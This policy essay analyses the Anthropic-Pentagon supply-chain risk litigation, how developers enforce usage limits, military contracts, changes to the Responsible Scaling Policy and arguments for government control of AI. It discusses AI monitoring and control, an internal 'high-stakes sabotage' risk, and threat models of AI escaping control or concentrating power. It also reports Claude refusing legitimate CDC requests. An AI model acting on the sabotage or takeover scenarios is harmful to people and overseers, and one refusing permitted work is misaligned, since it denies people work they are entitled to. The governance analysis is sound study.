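Lin then held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, because Congress was worried about covert attacks and malicious code, while Anthropic had openly argued about contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He gave Congress no discussion of less drastic measures. The Pentagon's regulations called for its intelligence chief to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it.

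On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin found direct evidence of this in officials' statements. Michael had written that the risk rose when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". When Lin asked at a hearing whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

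Lin also found that the government had violated due process when it publicly labeled Anthropic, an American company, a national security risk and shut it out of federal work without first telling it the reasons or letting it respond. She saw no emergency that justified this and noted that the government had kept discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled on some counts for several agencies that had done little to carry out the ban. She repeated that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The government had already conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

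### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

The judges in Washington had signalled a different view in April, when they refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. The three were Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, according to *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, reports that they weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference with military technology during a war.

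On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees.

Katsas focused on the word "manipulate". The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its product under the 2018 law by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, because this deliberately changes how the product works, even though Anthropic acted openly and, as Katsas put it, with "noble intentions". Anthropic had argued that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to hostile acts. The majority answered that people also manipulate things for innocent reasons, and that Congress had written the law to cover what a supplier does to a product regardless of motive.

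MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas, writing for the majority, described Anthropic as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would "fail to engage" when needed. The claim about training is the most important factual claim in the opinion, and it is partly a prediction that Anthropic could train a future version to enforce the two limits. Lin had found that the limits were only contractual at the time and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

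Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could have used a milder remedy, such as ending its contract. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It doubted that the designation had done much extra damage to Anthropic's reputation, because the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

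Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented. She interpreted "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, as courts often do with a general phrase at the end of a list, and took it to mean other kinds of hostile or deceptive interference. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor could have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat".

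National Law Review shows how far the majority's reading could extend. Many software companies can cut off customers who do not pay, and most can send out updates that change how a product works. Either ability could make a supplier a risk if motive is irrelevant. A future secretary might never use the power that way, but the majority's reading of "manipulate" gives these companies little protection. Kevin Frazier (2026) also sides with the dissent, arguing in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary, while Congress's discussions of the law point to a different kind of threat.

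### Why the courts disagreed

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government owed it notice beforehand | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
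| Outcome | Struck down the designation, the contractor ban and agencies' orders to stop using Claude | Upheld the designation |

The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part but said Section 4713 did not require one, so both rulings could be right on that point.

The courts disagreed on the Constitution, drawing opposite conclusions from some of the same facts. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after Amodei had criticised its position in public. The D.C. Circuit took this as evidence that the department cared about the contract term and did not mind the criticism. Lin concluded that officials were ready to make a deal in private while making an example of the company in public.

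Lin was also judging broader actions than the designation at issue in Washington. A disagreement about contract terms can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it cannot easily explain why housing regulators had to stop too, or why contractors had to end business unrelated to the military. The Washington designation looks more like an ordinary decision by a customer. Even so, the same officials made both designations on the same day after the same public posts, so it is hard to believe that criticism drove one and had no part in the other.

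### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

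The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split decision and the conflict with California also help Anthropic.

On 2 April the government asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to overturn Lin's temporary March injunction in the California case. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it did on 25 September. Lin had already issued her final judgment in August. A final injunction normally replaces a temporary one, so the government would have to challenge the August decision to have the injunction lifted.

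For now, other agencies may use Claude, and so may defence contractors outside their military work. But National Law Review notes that contractors cannot easily tell whether the ban covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract. Some may drop Anthropic altogether, which would give the Pentagon part of the boycott that Lin struck down. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, observes that the government "only had to win once" to create this risk.

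### How a company can enforce a limit

A company can write its limits into a contract, as Anthropic did. Both sides then know what is forbidden, and the company can sue if its customer breaks the terms. But it first has to discover the breach. Anthropic could not do this itself on classified networks, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word or on someone else to reveal a violation.

Other companies accepted limits based on the law, such as the "lawful operational use" wording in the May agreements for classified networks. Under these limits, the supplier does not have to decide which missions are acceptable, and the customer does not have to ask its permission. In practice, the government's lawyers make the first judgment about what is lawful, often in secret. The limits also change whenever the law does. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, this wording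 permits the kind of surveillance he is worried about.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. A trained refusal works even where the company cannot see the user, which makes it stronger than a contract clause on a classified network. It is also imprecise, because a model judges a request mostly from the text it is given, and a harmless request about an attack can look much like a dangerous one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its legitimate requests, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. None of the military refusals that PJ Media lists appears to involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance either.

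The D.C. Circuit ruling also makes it legally risky to train a model to refuse, because the majority treated trained refusals as manipulation. If the ruling stands, a company that sells to the Pentagon has a reason to keep its limits in written terms, where they are hardest to enforce, instead of training them into the model. The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for fewer refusals showed that it knows training can change what a model will do.

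The remaining method is to put safeguards around the model, but whoever runs the system decides whether they have any effect. In its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. The military version, Claude Gov, had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

OpenAI's agreement raises the same issue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had secured the guarantees that Anthropic had failed to get. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* explains that OpenAI would restrict autonomous killing and mass surveillance through its own usage constraints instead of binding contract terms. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His company had just lost the business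 to OpenAI, so his opinion needs independent support.

The public record does not show whether OpenAI has more control over military use of its models than Anthropic had, because the government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's contract. The OpenAI engineers who work alongside military users may learn things that Anthropic never could, but their stated job is to help people use the models, not to enforce limits on use. OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov if it runs its own filters on the classified network, but if the Pentagon runs them, OpenAI must rely mostly on the Pentagon's promise to respect the limits.

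Google's position is harder to judge without its contract for classified work. The May wording that it accepted sets no limit beyond the law.

### What the case changes about control

The dispute was about who decides what the military may use a model for. On that question, the courts have settled only that the Pentagon does not have to accept a supplier's limits. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit both treated its freedom to buy elsewhere as beyond question. Neither court decided whether the government can force a company to supply a model without limits, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Either side can walk away, but under the D.C. Circuit ruling the government may officially find that a company that does so endangers national security.

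The companies still shape their models' values and can train them to refuse whatever they choose, but the Pentagon may now exclude a company for some of those choices. That pressure also affects a company's public models if it trains them in similar ways to its government models.

Who can stop a model depends on where it runs. A company can switch off a service on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but not a copy on a classified network. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but the government eventually said that only the Pentagon could do so.

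Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to sell to other agencies and to contractors' civilian businesses, unless the Ninth Circuit reverses it. The case had little bearing on whether companies may build a model.

A limit that one company sets binds only that company's model. Anthropic's refusal could delay the Pentagon only until the department replaced Claude with models from companies that accepted lawful use as the standard. Anthropic kept its limits, but it did not stop the military from using AI for autonomous weapons or surveillance. Preventing those uses would require every capable supplier to refuse them or Congress to write the limits into law.

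## Whether a company that warns of AI's dangers should take military contracts

Anthropic lost its military business because it insisted on two limits, but some of its critics think it should never have sought that business. In January 2026, the company was building advanced AI and supplying it to the world's most powerful military. That month, weeks before the break with the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" from the technology and might not be mature enough to wield it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

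Critics argue that a company should do nothing to speed the development of advanced AI if it believes the technology may escape human control or let a few people dominate everyone else. In their view, building frontier models and selling them to an army does speed it, so the company either doubts its own warnings or is acting against them.

The argument fails if other developers would build and sell similar systems anyway, because a worried company might then reduce the danger by taking part. Amodei holds this view, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so when many developers can build it, how they do so matters enormously. Taking part could fail to reduce the danger, but doing it for this reason is consistent with warning about AI.

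Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Anthropic's belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models, since researchers cannot study dangers in systems they do not have. But a company could do all of that research and sell only to civilians, so this argument for building AI does not by itself justify selling it to an army.

### The case for taking the contracts

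Amodei's main reason for taking military contracts is to defend democracies. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) rejects the Pentagon's terms, but it opens by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. If AI comes to decide wars, democracies without it will be unable to defend themselves against autocracies that have it. People who fear that AI will concentrate power have reason to fear this outcome too, because an autocracy has no free elections or independent courts to restrain it.

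In his January essay Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. The limit on surveillance follows from that rule, but the limit on weapons does not. He has never rejected autonomous weapons outright. He wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

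Anthropic has given up revenue for this view. Amodei says it lost several hundred million dollars when it cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, more than the Pentagon could have paid under the 2025 contract. Direct revenue therefore doesn't explain the military work well, although a foothold in government can be worth more than the first contract.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that some officials considered Anthropic a big reason why the United States was probably 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for national defence. The officials were anonymous and gave no measurements. The Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work within months, which suggests that it needed a frontier model more than it needed Claude specifically.

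Working with the government could also help the company protect its models from theft. Developers worry that a foreign state will steal a model's weights. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that companies cannot yet meet the highest of RAND's security standards and would probably need help from national security agencies to meet them. That is a good reason to cooperate with those agencies on security, but the company could do so without supplying models for military operations.

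The remaining reason to take military contracts is influence. According to this argument, a company that supplies the Pentagon can set terms and precedents that an outsider cannot, while a company that refuses leaves the work to less scrupulous firms. Amodei calls the general version a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and so puts pressure on its rivals to copy them.

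### What happened when other companies refused

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

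The protest by Google's employees kept the company out of weapons work for almost seven years, but Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work and built the Maven Smart System, which later used Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic, whose founders created it to be careful with AI, thus helped run a programme that Google's employees had found unacceptable.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI, which is also Amodei's argument. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity projects with DARPA.

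| Company | Earlier rule | What changed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | From 2018, no AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Dropped the pledge in February 2025 | Accepts "lawful operational use" on classified networks |
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | Removed the ban in January 2024 | Accepts lawful use, with constraints that it says it applies itself |
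| Anthropic | From 2024, military use with two exceptions | Refused in February 2026 to drop the exceptions | Shut out of the Pentagon's systems |

Employees had less power by 2026 than in 2018. Google fired about 50 workers in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the two uses Anthropic had refused. In March more than 30 of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed in a personal capacity a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over its Pentagon agreement.

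OpenAI amended that agreement within days to add wording about surveillance of Americans. The protests may have helped to change some terms, but neither company gave up its contract.

These cases support the claim that when one company refuses military work, another takes it. But so far companies have only refused one at a time, so there is no evidence here of what a joint refusal could achieve.

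### The case against

Military contracts threaten a frontier company's independence more through politics than through money, because the Pentagon provides too small a share of its revenue to make it dependent. The government that buys the models also tests them, can delay their release, and after a dispute can damage a supplier's business with everyone else. A company with classified contracts has more to lose by criticising the government, so it may keep quiet about the dangers it was founded to warn of. Anthropic did not keep quiet, but its competitors saw the harm it suffered as a result.

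A military supplier also takes on responsibility for events it cannot see. Amodei did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike that killed the Iranian schoolchildren. That ignorance is hard to reconcile with the warnings in Anthropic's own safety policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a category for "high-stakes sabotage", in which AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets take actions that make a later global catastrophe more likely. The policy treats this as mostly a danger inside AI companies for now, but says it may come to apply to systems inside governments. A company that believes this has strong reason to keep its models out of places where it cannot monitor them.

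Critics also doubt that a company's promises will last once they become expensive, and their main evidence is what happened to that same policy.

### The pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help in making biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its existing models became too capable for its safeguards. The company hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would eventually turn it into law.

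On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no such pledge. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the same day. None of the reasons Anthropic gave for the change concerns the Pentagon, and no evidence connects the two events.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause dangerous development mostly concern its competitors. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also admitted that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models did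 well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous.

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and no competitor will soon have a similarly powerful model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The policy does not require a delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

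Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. They say a footnote had always let the company loosen its safeguards in some circumstances, at first only in an "extreme emergency", but a later version extended this to any case in which a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. They blame Anthropic for letting people think the pledge was firm, and they think dropping it makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely.

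Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. The old policy had also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. But Anthropic still judges its own progress in most cases, and Williams and Freund warn that other developers may also weaken their commitments without publishing similar reports.

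Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected people to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments" but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. That is accurate, but critics object to this very ability, because a promise that its maker can revise at will gives outsiders little protection. By July the company had revised the policy four more times, according to the change log in the newer edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026).

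Money may have played a part. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, which concedes that this does not prove a connection. A week before the change, Amodei acknowledged the tension between safety and commercial pressure, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

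The blog's title does not fit the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic knew from Hegseth's threats that keeping its two limits could be expensive, and it kept them. It may have treated the pause pledge differently because keeping that pledge would have meant losing its place among the leading developers, which it considers essential to its mission. Critics who fear that the company will drop any promise that threatens that place can still cite the pause pledge.

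### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say the company warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

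At least 80 prominent people signed the petition, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Leaders of groups that want to halt AI development signed, as did the entrepreneurs Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, who want it to go faster. Some signatories have competing interests, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, which sells models to the Pentagon.

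The statement does not mention military contracts, but it is relevant to them because the argument from influence requires the public to trust the company with the influence it gains.

The evidence is strongest for the charge about racing. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next, a "virtuous cycle" that may give it a competitive advantage. By September, Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. The same month, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026).

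Anthropic weakened its pledge openly. It announced the change, published its reasons and had an executive defend it in Time.

The evidence for the charge about lobbying is mixed. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a Brazilian report, compares the Center's complaints with Anthropic's record. Anthropic asked for changes to a strict California bill in 2024 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it. In 2025 the company supported a milder California law on transparency. The Center thinks Anthropic backs rules it already meets and resists rules that would constrain it.

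A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that it would override too much state law in return for a weak federal standard. His *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the text to leave states a larger role.

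Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's request for comment on the statement. Amodei replied in his essay of 30 November to the broader criticism. He wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, but that he was convinced it needed to slow down. He proposed a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

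Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Its policy probably did not require either step, since Anthropic was not clearly far ahead and its competitors had not all shown that their models were safe.

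A critic could answer that nobody outside the company can check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that only Anthropic knows the original date, and that it told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. That disclosure is evidence that the delay was real, because a company faces legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus. But the delay was a modest sacrifice, and new versions of Claude had gone on sale ten days before the share listing.

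Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* criticises the signatories, arguing that several of their organisations want power too, since they propose limits on chips and research that only a strong central authority could enforce. It is fair to question their proposals on this ground, but doing so does not answer their charges against Anthropic.

### The criticism from the other side

The Pentagon's supporters accept the contracts but object to the limits, because they think a company that forbids lawful military uses is putting its own judgement above that of an elected government. According to mayaakim's *Same Stance, Different Dance*, Michael called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex". A senior official argued on practical grounds that Anthropic's limits left large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier, according to Scientific American.

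This criticism challenges the central claim of the argument from influence, that a supplier can set terms from inside. That prospect is attractive to people who trust the supplier, but the Pentagon sees a contractor using the military's dependence to make policy. A company that openly gives influence as its reason for selling has little ground to complain about that view.

Anthropic's defenders reply that it did not impose its limits on the Pentagon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* notes that the Pentagon had agreed to them in the original contract. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, thinks the Pentagon had a legitimate principle and "a terrible strategy for enforcing it". Both points are sound. A customer that freely accepts a condition still controls its policy, and it can refuse the condition when the contract comes up for renewal.

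In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it should pass laws against them, because barriers that depend on a company's goodwill do not last. Such laws would answer the democratic objection to Anthropic setting these limits itself, since voters elect Congress. Until Congress acts, however, a company still has to decide what it will sell.

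### What working inside achieved

From 2024 until autumn 2025, the argument from influence seemed correct, because the Pentagon accepted both limits. But Anthropic had no competitor on the classified networks, and the Pentagon had not yet tried to remove the limits.

Anthropic's popularity with its users did not help it in its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials privately told Axios that they wanted Claude for warfare and cyber defence, but a person familiar with Hegseth's thinking said his bottom line was still "all lawful uses". The military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran a day after Hegseth announced the designation (WBUR, 2026). The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to allow a phase-out period, but it conceded nothing on the limits. It also never accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on the reliability of autonomous weapons.

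The May agreements with Anthropic's competitors and the D.C. Circuit ruling also set precedents against Anthropic. Any company that wants to impose limits now has a weaker position than Anthropic had in 2024.

Anthropic's influence worked better outside the military, where it did not require a Pentagon contract. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and such frameworks have informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments also pressed companies to adopt them at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. Amodei also describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that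 some recruits say what Anthropic wants to hear, and adds that a company could set such an example from second place.

Anthropic may even have sped up the uses it feared by being the first to work inside the Pentagon, because its work showed the department what such models could do. By the time of the dispute, the department knew it wanted them, and competitors were ready to supply them without the limits. But if Anthropic had stayed out, another company might have taken its place just as quickly.

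Having military contracts did let Anthropic publicly refuse two uses of its AI that most people had never considered. The refusal drew attention to those uses, prompted protests at other companies and led to Judge Lin's ruling that officials may not punish a contractor for its public criticism. A company that had never sold to the Pentagon could have made the same arguments, but probably with less effect.

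On this record, a company cannot justify military contracts mainly by the limits it hopes to set. It would need either to believe the defence work is worth doing even if the customer later removes every condition, or to be ready to leave when that happens. Amodei only partly holds the first view. He thinks the country needs the work but will not do all of it, and in February he let the Pentagon find a supplier that would.

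## The case for government control

Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon because it owned its model and could choose what work to sell. Supporters of government control think no company should have that choice once AI becomes powerful enough to threaten the state. They think elected officials have more right than executives to direct the technology. They also think only a government can protect it from foreign spies or make every developer slow down at once.

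Proposals from advocates of government control range from full nationalisation, in which the government takes ownership or direct command of AI companies, to a small public shareholding with no say in how the companies operate. An argument for one of these proposals often provides little support for the others.

### The monopoly on force

The economist Noah Smith argues for government control in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, written during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. He says a state can make laws and protect its citizens only if no private group can defeat it militarily, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Many people in the AI industry expect their technology to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, and Smith thinks a company that demands full control of it is in effect asking to own one.

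Smith writes that if Anthropic built superintelligence first and could control it, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth" whether he accepted the title or not. If several companies built it, their leaders would rule as "warlords" and governments would answer to them. Smith calls Amodei a friend and accuses the Trump administration of lawlessness, but he still concludes that nobody can expect a state, democratic or otherwise, to let this happen.

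This is true only if AI becomes strong enough to defeat an army and its owner can control it. If nobody can control superintelligence, a government that takes over the project will lose control of it just as the company would have. Smith himself makes a case for regulation rather than nationalisation. He asks why anyone may use AI agents without a licence or monitoring when the law restricts guns and tanks.

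### The nuclear analogy

Amodei has himself compared AI to nuclear weapons. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked in March 2026 what would follow if the comparison were literally true. The blogger Gruber (2026) and Smith both quote his reasoning, which has five steps:

1. International law ultimately depends on power.
2. Some weapons limit what even the strongest state can do. The United States can bomb Iran, but it cannot bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
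3. If AI becomes that powerful, a company that builds it and sets conditions on its use is creating a power base that could rival the US military.
4. No government will tolerate an independent power of that kind.
5. The company must therefore leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader.

Thompson accepts that current models are far from rivalling the military. He mostly predicts how governments will behave. A state might crush a company that had become too powerful even if the state would use the technology worse, so his prediction does not show that government control is desirable. To show that it is, he relies on the same democratic argument as the Pentagon.

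*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* is an essay from a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in how the government treats technology companies. It includes a thought experiment that puts the reader in President Truman's position in mid-1945, planning a bloody invasion of Japan. A private company called McBombalds has two atomic bombs ready, but it will only supply a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated areas. The company also keeps its own arsenal, which it can use without the switch. The essay concedes that Truman's best response is not obvious, but concludes that critics of government control must explain why someone else deserves the power.

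That is a fair demand, but Anthropic's position differs from that of McBombalds. McBombalds is the only supplier and keeps working bombs of its own, while the Pentagon soon found replacements for Claude. McBombalds can also build a switch into the government's weapon, but according to Judge Lin's findings, Anthropic had no such switch.

The analogy between AI and nuclear technology is partly sound. Both have civilian and military uses, either could let a small group kill very large numbers of people, and a state that leads in either could gain a decisive advantage in war. They differ in how easily a state can contain them. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, points out that guards can fence off a reactor and inspectors can check an enrichment plant, but models are code, and anyone can download capable Chinese ones. This is a strong objection to nationalising AI in general, but it is weaker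 for the most advanced models, because developers need enormous data centres to train them. Khanna accepts that the analogy "holds some water" for these models.

State ownership of AI also carries a domestic danger that state ownership of nuclear weapons does not, because officials could use a frontier model to read citizens' messages and influence their opinions.

Even a perfect analogy with nuclear weapons would not prove that the state should own AI companies. The US government owns its warheads, but private companies make parts for them and run most of the country's nuclear power stations under licence. By the same logic, the government would own any superintelligent weapons and license the rest of the industry. Thompson's fifth step does not require state ownership either, because a company can obey a law without the state owning it.

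The analogy supports government ownership only if a company could become too strong to regulate. But such a company could also defy a takeover. The government would have to act while regulation could still work, so this risk is a reason to act early. Ownership's one remaining advantage is that officials inside a project might notice a sudden gain in AI ability that a company would hide from a regulator, though inspectors stationed in the laboratories could provide much of the same information.

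### Who answers for the decisions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, made an influential case for a government project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the section "IV. The Project", he argues that superintelligence should not be "under the unilateral command of a random CEO". An executive who controlled it could overthrow the government, and might not need employees' help, because AI would already do most of their work.

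Aschenbrenner admits that the armed forces could seize power too, but says that laws, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have held them back for centuries. He thinks AI companies' safeguards have a much worse record, and says their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was probably thinking of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

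The state's safeguards depend on people too. A president who wants to use the army against the public needs many soldiers to obey. If AI can replace those soldiers, they can no longer block an illegal order by refusing it, just as employees replaced by AI cannot stop an executive. A government project would therefore need new safeguards, and Aschenbrenner says hardly anyone has worked on them. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders and that Congress know about it from the start, since officials hid the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, even from the vice president. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

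Lin found that officials in the current administration had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and the same officials could direct a national project. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Smith quotes, agrees that companies should probably not set policy for the military. But he thinks the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract, and says that American policymaking has become more "arbitrary, and capricious" with each president.

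Aschenbrenner wants a government project "regardless of the Administration". That position is defensible if voters can remove a bad government before it does lasting harm. But a government with superintelligence might be able to avoid removal by surveilling its opponents or swaying the public. Government control is therefore safe only if checks on the president are in place before superintelligence is built.

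### Spies and slowdowns

The security argument is more practical. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and AI researchers. They conclude that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. They also say that an attacker with $20,000 could disable some multibillion-dollar facilities for six months, and that the owners could prevent this for a few hundred thousand dollars. Companies underinvest in such protection, they argue, because the market does not reward it.

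Many of the Harrises' sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check how far the spying has gone. But RAND reached a similar conclusion, so the need for government help is well supported. The case for government ownership is weaker, because the Harrises want the government to secure the existing laboratories even if it never starts a national project, and the Pentagon already vets private contractors who handle secrets.

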